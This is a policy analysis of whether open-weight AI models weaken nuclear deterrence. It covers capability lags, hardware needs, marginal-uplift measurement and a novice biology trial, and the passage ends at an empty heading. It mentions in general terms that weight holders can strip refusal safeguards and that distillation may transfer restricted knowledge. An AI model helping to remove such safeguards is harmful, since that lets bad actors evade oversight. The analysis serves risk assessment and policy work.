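# Whether open-weight AI models can endanger national security and weaken nuclear deterrence

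## The claim and what is needed to judge it

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with enough hardware can download the weights, run the model privately and modify it. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a licensed provider, and users send it requests and receive answers without access to the weights. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude work this way.

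In the summer of 2026, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the performance of the leading American models and prompted a public dispute over whether the open release of capable models endangers national security. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter asking the US government to leave such models unrestricted, and Anthropic was the most prominent firm not to sign. Much of the dispute is about hacking, biology and trade. A narrower claim is that open releases could give hostile states or armed groups abilities that weaken nuclear deterrence, the practice of preventing an attack by credibly threatening nuclear retaliation. Sceptics reply that such actors can already find most of the information but lack nuclear material,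 sensors and physical access.

### What a release makes impossible

A fully open-source model comes with its training data and code, according to the Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*. Most open-weight models are not fully open-source because their datasets or training methods remain proprietary, according to *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). The difference matters little for security, since the weights alone are enough to run and modify the model.

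The developer of a closed model can read the traffic on its servers and notice when a user keeps returning to the same dangerous subject. It can close that user's account, or ask for proof of identity before giving anyone access. If the model turns out to be more dangerous than it appeared in tests, the developer can fix it or take it offline. Once the weights are public, the developer can't do any of this for the copies that other people hold.

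Developers also give their models safeguards, meaning training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Someone who holds the weights can remove them. (Nuclear policy uses the same word differently: IAEA safeguards are the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that no state diverts nuclear material to weapons.)

However, RUSI, a British defence institute, observes in *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* that most documented criminal use of AI so far has involved closed models. This record may understate the misuse of open models, because some of RUSI's cases come from the developers of closed models, who can monitor their own servers, while nobody can count the misuse of a model that runs offline. Closed weights can also be stolen. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former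 Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang call it implausible that AI companies could soon protect their weights against the most capable states. If they are right, whether a model is open or closed matters least for those states.

### How nuclear deterrence works

A threat of nuclear retaliation deters only if the state making it could still carry it out after absorbing a first strike. Strategists call this ability second-strike capability. States protect it by making some of their weapons hard to find or destroy. They put missiles on submarines, on mobile launchers and in hardened silos. When two opponents both have a secure second-strike capability, each can devastate the other no matter who fires first, a condition called mutual assured destruction.

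A few surviving weapons may be enough. Suppose that an attacker would gain G from a first strike, would suffer damage D if the victim retaliated, and puts the chance of retaliation at p. Striking then pays only if

G > p × D.

If the attacker thinks losing several cities is a hundred times as bad as the gain is good, any chance of retaliation (p) above 1 per cent should deter it. A p that low is hard to achieve. Suppose a state has four missile submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all four is 0.9 to the fourth power, or about 66 per cent, which leaves roughly a one in three chance that at least one submarine survives to fire. To reduce that chance below 1 per cent, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.75 per cent against each submarine.

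This calculation is crude. Leaders in a crisis may not reason this way, and some strategists doubt that a handful of surviving weapons would deter a determined opponent or protect an ally. The main weakness is that the calculation treats each submarine's chance of being found as independent of the others. A single new method that exposed every submarine at once would make four boats little safer than one, which is why worries about technology and deterrence tend to focus on breakthroughs in detection. Also, p is the attacker's own estimate, so an attacker who wrongly believes it has found every boat may still strike.

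A counterforce attack targets an opponent's nuclear forces to prevent or limit retaliation. It need not destroy every weapon if the attacker has missile defences to stop the few that remain. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that the Cold War superpowers realised such defences could upset the balance between them, and agreed to limit them in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

Counterforce can do harm even if nobody attempts it. If two governments in a crisis each fear that their missiles would not survive a first strike, waiting is dangerous for both, and each knows that the other has the same reason to strike first. Crisis stability is the opposite condition, in which neither side gains by striking first. A government that doubts it could strike back may also prepare to launch faster, for instance as soon as its radars report an attack, which makes a false report more dangerous.

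Weapons that survive an attack are of no use without nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). These are the people and systems that warn of an attack, support the decision to use nuclear weapons and carry the order to the forces. If warning fails, a state may miss a real attack or react to a false alarm. If decision support fails, a leader may act on false information. If the order never arrives, a surviving submarine will not fire. Interference with NC3 can therefore prevent justified retaliation or provoke a strike that is not justified.

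Governments are bringing AI into military decisions. Robin Geiss, director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), warned in October 2026 that this comes at the expense of human judgement, including in the nuclear domain, according to dpa-AFX's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare*. That danger is real, but it does not depend on developers publishing their models' weights.

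### The claim as a chain of premises

Stated in full, the claim runs as follows.

1. A developer publishes the weights of a model that can do some task bearing on nuclear weapons or nuclear forces.
2. A hostile actor gets help from this model that it could not have got equally well elsewhere.
3. The help removes the obstacle that had been holding the actor back.
4. With the obstacle gone, the actor can reduce a nuclear state's ability or will to retaliate.
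5. The states under threat cannot adapt in time.
6. Therefore the release weakens nuclear deterrence.

The conclusion needs all five premises. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 per cent. They are surely not independent, because a much more capable model would make several of them more likely at once. Still, evidence that a model can answer some nuclear physics questions does not prove the conclusion, though it is easy to write as if it did.

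The chain leaves the actor unnamed, and it reads quite differently depending on who takes the place.

In the terrorist version, a non-state group gets a nuclear weapon. It would need fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction) and would have to build a working device from it. The result could be the worst terrorist attack in history. Premise 4 fits this case badly, because a group with one bomb cannot destroy the submarines of the state it attacks. The group does escape deterrence, since it has no cities of its own to lose. A government that supplied the material would still have reason to fear retaliation if investigators could trace the material back to it. So the terrorist version describes a catastrophe that deterrence may fail to prevent, but it does not show that deterrence between states would weaken.

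In the weaker-state version of the claim, a government without a large arsenal gains the means to build a nuclear weapon or to threaten a nuclear power in some other way, such as by disrupting its warning systems. If the state builds a weapon, the older nuclear powers keep their capabilities, but their threats against it lose some force because it can retaliate. This reduces their willingness to act more than their ability. The danger may also begin before the weapon exists, because a rival may consider attacking the programme. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling the Chinese nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

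In the rival version, a major power gains the means to disarm its opponent, by finding its submarines and mobile launchers or by paralysing its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). This is the only version that directly concerns second-strike capability. But the role of openness is hardest to explain here, because a major power can build or steal advanced models and has little need to download one, and a public release reaches the intended victim on the same day. Such a release would give one side an advantage only if that side could make better use of the model because it already had the satellites, undersea sensors and accurate missiles that the model's analysis would serve.

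### Who holds which part of the claim

Prominent warnings about open-weight models and about AI's effect on nuclear deterrence often come from the same people, but this does not mean they think open-weight models weaken deterrence.

Hendrycks and colleagues come closest to making the whole claim. They grant that open releases have clear benefits, including for safety research, but want developers to weigh harms and benefits strictly before each release because it can't be reversed. They urge caution because users can train a published model further for harmful ends, its safeguards are easy to remove, misuse is hard to monitor, and later improvements can make the model much more capable than it was when its developer tested it. They write that releasing models capable of creating weapons of mass destruction would be "irresponsible". Their argument focuses on biological weapons, and they want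 an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model with the skill of an expert virologist. They think publicly releasing weights with such destructive uses may be a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing them, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to use a biological weapon.

The paper discusses nuclear deterrence elsewhere, in a passage on rival states. It says AI might help a state invent "superweapons", some of which could erode mutual assured destruction. Its examples are a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide, AI systems that pinpoint mobile launchers, elaborate deceptions that confuse an opponent's view of events, and a missile defence good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. It doesn't estimate how likely any of these is or what equipment it would take. The extreme case it warns about is one state's sole possession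 of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Open release is close to the reverse of this. The paper therefore relies on the threat that rivals will sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects to counter superweapons, but proposes restricting access to chips and weights to counter terrorism.

They connect the two discussions only once, in a comparison of policies that associates open weights with a world in which everyone, "including rogue states", holds AI that can be turned into a weapon. This somewhat supports the weaker-state version of the claim, but leaves open what such a state could do against a nuclear power.

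Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, separates the two dangers. In a post that Anthropic published in July 2026, he denied ever having called for a ban on open-weight models. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to achieve permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He writes that whether the models have open weights is "irrelevant" to this fear, and that the most dangerous one might be a model trained in secret for the Chinese army and security services. His lesser fear is misuse for cyber and biological attacks. He thinks open-weight models may carry more risk of this than closed ones because guardrails are hard to apply, use is hard to monitor, and nobody can withdraw a released model.

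Six months earlier, Amodei had made a similar distinction in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asked what a national security adviser should fear if a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appeared around 2027, and he separated terrorists using AI for destruction from a dictator or rogue company using it to seize power. The second category includes upsetting the existing balance of power, so a means of disarming a nuclear opponent would belong there. That category is defined by who controls the AI, and whether its weights are open has no obvious bearing on it.

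Amodei's firm sells closed models, and The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* notes that critics accuse it of talking down open ones to protect its business. The suspicion is fair to raise, but it gives more reason to doubt his misuse argument than his remark about irrelevance, which has no commercial benefit for his firm.

UNIDIR focuses on armed groups. In August 2025 it announced, in *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence*, a project on how malicious actors might acquire AI, with case studies on converted commercial drones and the malicious use of open-source language models. The institute complained that earlier discussion had mostly reduced the subject to autonomous weapons falling into the wrong hands. UNIDIR's *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, November 2026) discusses the growing risk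 that open-source AI spreads among malicious non-state actors, and why policy has not kept pace. This concern is relevant to the actor in the terrorist version of the claim, but it does not by itself explain how that actor could get from a downloaded model to a nuclear weapon.

Others who study AI-enabled terrorism also tend to focus on non-nuclear weapons. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, says that AI developers and government institutes now treat a major cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. It does not list nuclear attack. On the opposing side, the Cato Institute calls the belief that open models are inherently dangerous misguided, and sees a greater risk in government restrictions on innovation and liberty. It allows that cybersecurity and the use of Chinese models in some infrastructure deserve discussion.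 General arguments like this one, and general warnings about open models, cannot establish whether a particular nuclear route is open.

### The five questions

One can settle the matter by using five questions to test each premise in every proposed route from an open release to weaker deterrence.

1. **Can an open-weight model do the task?** The task has to be the one that the route requires. A high score on physics questions is only indirect evidence that a model could help a team to run an enrichment plant, and skill at labelling photographs is only indirect evidence that it could track a mobile launcher under camouflage.

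2. **Could this actor get equal help elsewhere?** The comparison is with the baseline, meaning the web searches, textbooks, experts and other models that the actor could use anyway. Only the gain over that baseline, the marginal uplift, counts against the release. The answer depends on the actor, since a major power has laboratories of its own and a small group may have none. It also changes with time, because open-weight models follow closed ones after a lag.

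3. **Is knowledge or analysis what the actor lacks?** A model supplies information, reasoning and software. It does not supply plutonium, a satellite or a way into a guarded building. If one of those is the real obstacle, even excellent advice may change little, unless the advice helps the actor to get the missing thing.

4. **Would success reduce a nuclear state's ability or will to retaliate?** An attack can do terrible damage and leave deterrence where it was. If hackers cut off a city's electricity, the submarines are still at sea. On the other hand, a route might weaken deterrence without destroying anything, if it convinced one government that its weapons were no longer safe or left another unsure whom to punish.

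5. **Can defenders adapt in time?** Hendrycks and colleagues are pessimistic about biology and about critical infrastructure, where cures are slow to develop and operators may leave software unpatched for years or even decades. Nuclear forces may be quicker or slower, depending on what has to change. A navy can alter its patrols within weeks of learning about a new way to find submarines, but a quieter class of submarine takes many years to design and build. An open release does at least let the defender study the same model that the attacker has.

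## Who gains access through an open release, and how soon

An open release adds little for actors who already have an equally good model or who cannot run the one they download. Major nuclear powers, smaller states under sanctions, organised groups and individuals differ in which models they already have, what they can run, and how long they would otherwise have to wait for a comparable model.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

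The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures the lag with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. On this index, the lag averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025, and four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026.

For each day in the 2026 period, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the last day on which the best model of any kind was not clearly ahead of it. Benchmark scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the results. It counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. This test is generous to open-weight models, and when Epoch instead required the open-weight model's best-estimate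 score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

The method also starts counting the lag late. Suppose a closed model comes out in August and remains the best until November, and an open-weight model matches it the following April. Epoch's rule gives a lag of five months because the frontier was still at that level in November, even though an actor who wanted the August model's abilities has waited eight months.

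This may explain part of the difference between Epoch's figure and the one from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek itself reported, the model looked only two months behind. CAISI is an American agency grading a Chinese competitor, but it committed to its tests in advance, and some of them were private so that developers could not train their models for them.

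Epoch concedes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and that closed developers do not always release their best models, which suggests that the gap is longer than four months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it also cautions that evaluators may run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and poor hosting can make the models look worse than they are.

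How far an open model lags behind closed ones depends on the measure used. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. On an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, it matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that its overall ability was similar to that of a closed model from December 2025, a lag of six months, but that its hacking ability matched that of a model from February 2026, a lag of four. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) puts the lag in hacking at four to seven months.

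The newest figures are a little longer. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for hacking in October 2026 and, in September, at about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Taken together, these results suggest a lag of about four to eight months for an actor who can run the largest open-weight models.

The lag may not stay in that range. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The lag could lengthen again if the few Chinese companies that now produce most of the leading open-weight models stop publishing them. Alibaba already offers some of its Qwen models only as a service. In July 2026 Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open source, but The Wire China (2026) suggested that limits on open-weight models might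 now be necessary.

### Why the lag may be different for weapons work

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how uneven a model's abilities can be. Moonshot offered it as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (programming the parts of a website that users see). But Moonshot said in its launch post that K3 still trailed both models overall.

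*Kimi K3*, the technical summary Moonshot AI published with the weights, shows K3 nearly level with GPT-5.6 Sol on exam questions but well behind it on research problems. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, K3 scored 93.5 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 94.1. On CritPt, which uses research-level physics problems, K3 scored 23.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol 32.3.

The gap in hacking was even wider. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 on average reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. A weapons programme is more like research and long operations than an exam, so the fact that K3 scored nearly as well as the best closed models on exam questions is poor evidence that it would help such a programme as much as they could.

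The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, explains Kimi K3's shortfall in hacking. A plausible reason is that closed models refuse many requests for attack code, so their outputs contain few examples for another model to learn from. If so, distillation should also transfer weapons knowledge less well than ordinary skills, because closed models refuse requests for it too.

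AI systems are also weak at physical work. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI abilities as "jagged" because leading systems answer expert-level science questions but struggle to reason about physical space, count objects in an image or recover from basic errors in long tasks. These weaknesses would matter in a workshop or a laboratory, but they may not last, since scores on Epoch's furniture-assembly test rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months.

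In one respect, the benchmark lag understates how useful open-weight models are to a malicious user. A closed model that refuses a dangerous request doesn't help that user, however capable the model is, so the first model that helps may be an older open-weight one with its safeguards removed.

The effect of an open release also depends on how much ability the task needs. If models reached that level two years ago, open-weight models probably reached it long ago too, and the next release changes little. If no model has reached it yet, the lag between closed and open-weight models is roughly the warning time between the first closed model that can do the task and the first one that anyone can download.

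### What it takes to run the model

Published weights are useless without enough memory to hold them. The amount is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes that store each one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot stores most of them in four bits, or half a byte:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the 1,400 gigabytes of weights almost fill ten chips. At one byte per parameter, the weights would take up 2.8 terabytes and need twenty chips.

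The actual files are somewhat larger than calculated. The programmer Simon Willison reports a size of 1.56 terabytes (Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which raises the minimum from ten chips to twelve. The files are larger partly because Moonshot left some parts of the model, such as its vision component, at higher precision, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

For each word or piece of a word, K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters, less than 4 per cent. This saves computation but hardly any memory, because the selection changes from one piece to the next and all the parameters must be quickly accessible. The chips also need working memory for the text that the model is processing. According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips. That suits a company with many customers, but a small team that tolerates slow answers could manage with far fewer.

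Suppose that an H200 costs $35,000 to buy or $3 an hour to rent. Twelve would cost $420,000 to buy, before servers, networking and staff, or about $860 a day to rent. Most individuals could not afford to buy them, but a small company could, and renting them for a few weeks would cost less. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud-based chips.

Renting cloud hardware to run a model brings back some of the oversight that downloading was supposed to avoid, because the provider has a record of who paid and can close the account. The same is true of companies that host open-weight models and sell access to them. Anyone with a laptop can use a model as large as K3 through such a company, though not privately.

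Altering a model can take more hardware than running it. A standard method of retraining every parameter needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so K3 would need 45 terabytes, or more than 300 H200 GPUs. Other methods need less hardware because they leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones, so an actor who wants to change the model's behaviour seldom needs full retraining.

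Much smaller models run on a single computer. Google's Gemma 4 31B, released with open weights in April 2026, has 31 billion parameters. Stored at half a byte each, they take up 15.5 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end gaming graphics card. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models within a year. Someone with one good home computer is therefore likely to be about a year behind the frontier, compared with four to eight months for someone with a rack of data-centre chips.

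Despite these numbers, very large models can sometimes run outside a data centre. Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter predecessor of K3, ran at a usable speed on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, according to a developer quoted by Willison (2025). Four such machines would have enough memory to hold K3. The hardware requirements therefore rule out running K3 on an ordinary home computer, but they do not rule out its use by a determined hobbyist with savings or a well-funded armed group.

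### What each actor gains

The United States and China can build or steal leading models, so an open release adds little to what they can do. Theft may even serve them better, because they can steal a model before the developer releases it.

Open weights can give a major power independence from AI vendors. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that a government holding the weights can use a model on its own terms, whatever the vendor's policy. He cites the US government's decision in February 2026 to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and exclude it from government contracts. The paper is a single-author preprint with a sweeping thesis, but this limited argument is sound. It applies more strongly to nuclear powers without a leading AI developer, such as Russia and Pakistan, than to the United States or China, which could require their own companies to provide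 a private copy.

Smaller states under sanctions probably gain the most from an open release. They can already reach closed services through intermediaries and false identities, and Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies have found state-associated groups using AI tools in cyber operations. But the provider may notice and stop such use, and its records could reveal what the state is working on. Stealing the weights would avoid this, but it requires skilled hackers to break into a well-defended company. The thief would then have to work out how to run the stolen model, whereas Moonshot publishes K3 with sample code and a list of recommended software.

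Training a comparable model at home is much harder than running one. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. If an H200 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a thousand of them would need about 168 days if nothing went wrong. The state would also need the data and a team that knew how to train such a model.

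Money alone may not be enough. The United Arab Emirates, which is rich and not under sanctions, produced Falcon-40B in 2023. On Epoch's index, it scores 22 points below the original GPT-4, released the same year. The average gap on that index between the best open-weight and closed models was only 8 points in early 2026. Distillation would cost a sanctioned state less than training from scratch, but it requires a long series of queries to a closed model, which the provider may detect. The state would also need a reasonably good model to train on the answers, and earlier open releases already provide one.

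A state that downloads an open model therefore needs only a few dozen chips for its project, instead of thousands. Export controls are more likely to stop the larger purchase than the smaller one. The state also gets a capable model that nobody can monitor or withdraw, and its engineers can train the model further on the state's own technical documents.

Organised groups cannot realistically train a leading model, and few could steal one. Their main alternative is a closed service. Many evidently find that good enough, since most of the documented criminal cases RUSI reviewed involved closed models. An open-weight model offers a group more privacy and will not disappear partway through a long project, but getting the most from it requires money, a place to run the chips and at least one competent engineer. Özcan and colleagues write that open releases can lower the barrier to misuse for well-resourced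 actors, a description that fits wealthy criminal organisations better than most terrorist cells.

Individuals must trade ability for privacy. They can use the best closed models for a monthly fee, but the provider can monitor their use and refuse requests. A model on a home computer avoids the provider's oversight but is weaker. A person with ordinary hardware who wants help with something dangerous therefore gets roughly last year's best performance, without a colleague to catch the model's mistakes. Cheaper memory or better small models would reduce this handicap.

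### Military use so far

In the best-known military case, researchers linked to the Chinese military worked with Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, according to reports in 2024. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged military use as evidence that licences do little to prevent misuse, because Meta's terms explicitly prohibited military use. Once the researchers had the weights, Meta had no technical means of enforcing its terms.

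Later reports, from 2025 and 2026, concern the Chinese military's procurement or use of models from DeepSeek. They are weaker evidence about the effects of openness, because DeepSeek is a Chinese company and the military could presumably have obtained its models even if they had been closed. The release of Llama, by contrast, let Chinese researchers privately adapt a model from a rival country.

Reports of this kind can describe different stages of development. A research paper shows that a team built or tested something, perhaps only on a small set of examples. A procurement notice shows that some part of a military wants a product and may have the money for it. Neither establishes that soldiers rely on the system in operations, which would take evidence such as training records, captured equipment or observed use. The work with Llama is at the research stage, and a tender that mentions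 DeepSeek would show demand for the model but not what it can do in the field.

The Llama case suggests why a military might choose an open-weight model that is not the best available. Researchers who work with sensitive material cannot send it to an American company's servers, which limits their use of the better closed models. An open release can therefore matter to them well before open-weight models catch up with closed ones.

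## How to measure what a model adds to existing means

The reports about Llama don't show how much better the Chinese researchers did with it than they would have done without it. There are two ways to express that gain, the marginal uplift:

difference = chance of success with the model − chance of success with the baseline

ratio = chance of success with the model ÷ chance of success with the baseline

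The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a small group attempts a hard technical project, and a newly released open-weight model, together with web search, would give it a 6 per cent chance of finishing. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

| What the group would otherwise use | Chance without the new model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside help | 1% | +5 points | 6 |
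| Web search | 4% | +2 points | 1.5 |
| Web search and an older open-weight model | 5% | +1 point | 1.2 |
| Web search and the best closed model | 8% | −2 points | 0.75 |

A critic of the release could say that the model multiplies the group's chances by six, while its developer could say that it adds one percentage point, and both would be telling the truth. The critic's figure is less useful because it assumes the group has no search engine, and hardly anybody works without one. The last row holds only if the closed model would help the group. If the provider refused the group's requests or closed the group's account, the group would use the older open-weight model instead, and the new release would help it a little.

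Ratios can mislead when the chances are tiny. A model that raised the chance of success from one in a million to three in a million would triple it but change almost nothing. Expected harm depends on the difference in probability multiplied by the number of attempts. If fifty groups tried the project in the table, a rise in the chance of success from 5 to 6 per cent would mean an average of 3 successes instead of 2.5. Releasing the model might also tempt more groups to try. With ten more, the average would be 3.6. An experiment that assigns people to a task cannot detect this effect, because all its participants are already trying.

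### The marginal-risk framework

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives a six-step procedure for this comparison. It adapts the procedure from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system and how.

1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, what resources they have and what they would do with it.
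2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models, whether technical (such as spam filters) or legal.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the existing risk or get past the existing defences. A model that repeats what is on Wikipedia does neither.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to whatever is new, perhaps with open models of their own.
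6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, such as how fast models will improve or how cheap they will be to run.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding security flaws in software, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new ones as well. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models let people without special skills produce pictures of a chosen victim and the plausible defences looked weak. They made the judgement about software flaws in February 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools.

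They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They judged those studies insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong. For example, one had found that open models could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but such information was already online.

Several of the framework's authors worked for organisations that publish or distribute open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. The framework suits such organisations in one respect. Under it, an analysis that skips a step fails to establish a risk, so the burden of proof falls on whoever objects to a release. Someone more concerned that a release cannot be undone might want the developer to carry that burden instead.

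Kapoor and colleagues concede that their framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't include a comparison of risks and benefits, and that it covers only dangers already identified. It also has no step for assessing whether a successful attack would weaken nuclear deterrence.

### What the US government concluded

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, applied similar reasoning in July 2024, when it had to advise President Biden on whether to restrict the publication of weights. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that the evidence showed neither that restrictions were warranted nor that they would never be appropriate.

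NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology such as search engines, and greater with future releases than with models already available. The agency added the last condition because a restriction works best on weights that nobody has published yet.

NTIA wrote that no model of mid-2024, open or closed, offered uplift on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons over what was on the internet. That finding is now dated. NTIA also wrote that design information might not be the highest barrier to such weapons, and this point does not depend on how good the models are.

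The agency also noted that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model may appear only after its release. NTIA's partial answer was to test the leading closed models as an early warning, because open ones were likely to match them within months or years. At the present lag, that would give about four to eight months' warning.

Later official assessments have dealt mostly with Chinese models. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the risks are increasing as these models become more capable, and that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how they behave. Its other four findings concern American businesses' adoption of Chinese models, their reasons for adopting them, the extraction of capabilities from American models, and Beijing's strategy. The finding that risks are rising does not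 show whether the models add a lot or a little to what a hostile state or armed group can already do.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The best evidence on what AI adds to physical work comes from biology. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received only safety training and a short course on using AI. They worked on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who graded the results did not know which group each sample came from.

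The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These were closed models, but they ran without safety classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. In that respect they were more like an open-weight model with its safeguards removed than like the chatbots the public uses.

The main measure, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters, more than doubling it, or anything in between.

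Other measures favoured the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of them succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others. This gap narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was larger and significant among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps as well, and for 21 of these, a greater share of the AI group completed the step.

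Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model to the pooled results of all five tasks. They estimate that AI help multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of a positive effect is about 85 per cent. This analysis deserves less weight than a preregistered one because it was chosen after the fact, but it uses much more of the data.

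If a 1.4-fold gain per task multiplied from task to task, it would raise the chance of finishing three tasks by a factor of about 2.7. The trial shows no sign of this, since the same statistical model estimates a gain of about 1.3 for the whole core sequence.

The participants' conversations with the models suggest why the help was limited. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often proposed the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. People who used AI more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping.

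### What the null result can show

When planning their study, Hong and colleagues assumed that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Specialists and experienced forecasters in a companion survey predicted 12 per cent for the internet group and 27 per cent for the AI group. Both sets of numbers were much too high, so we should be wary of expert guesses about uplift, including guesses about nuclear work.

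The low success rates also made the trial less sensitive. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. It had a 73 per cent chance of detecting even a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17 per cent. Two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead.

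So the result is weak evidence that the models made no difference, but it is good evidence that an AI model of mid-2025 could not turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks. It is less informative about rare individuals. The person a security service worries about may be unusually gifted and persistent, and a group of 77 volunteers may not include anyone like that.

It is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, because both the models and people's skill in using them are improving.

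A state weapons programme is even less like the trial. Its engineers know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, and Hong and colleagues suggest that trained people get more out of AI for this reason. The trial may therefore understate what a model would add for a state. However, a state already has much better resources than a beginner with a search engine, so a model may add less to them. Results from growing cells in a laboratory are also a poor guide to how much a model would help in running an enrichment plant.

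### What tests of particular models add

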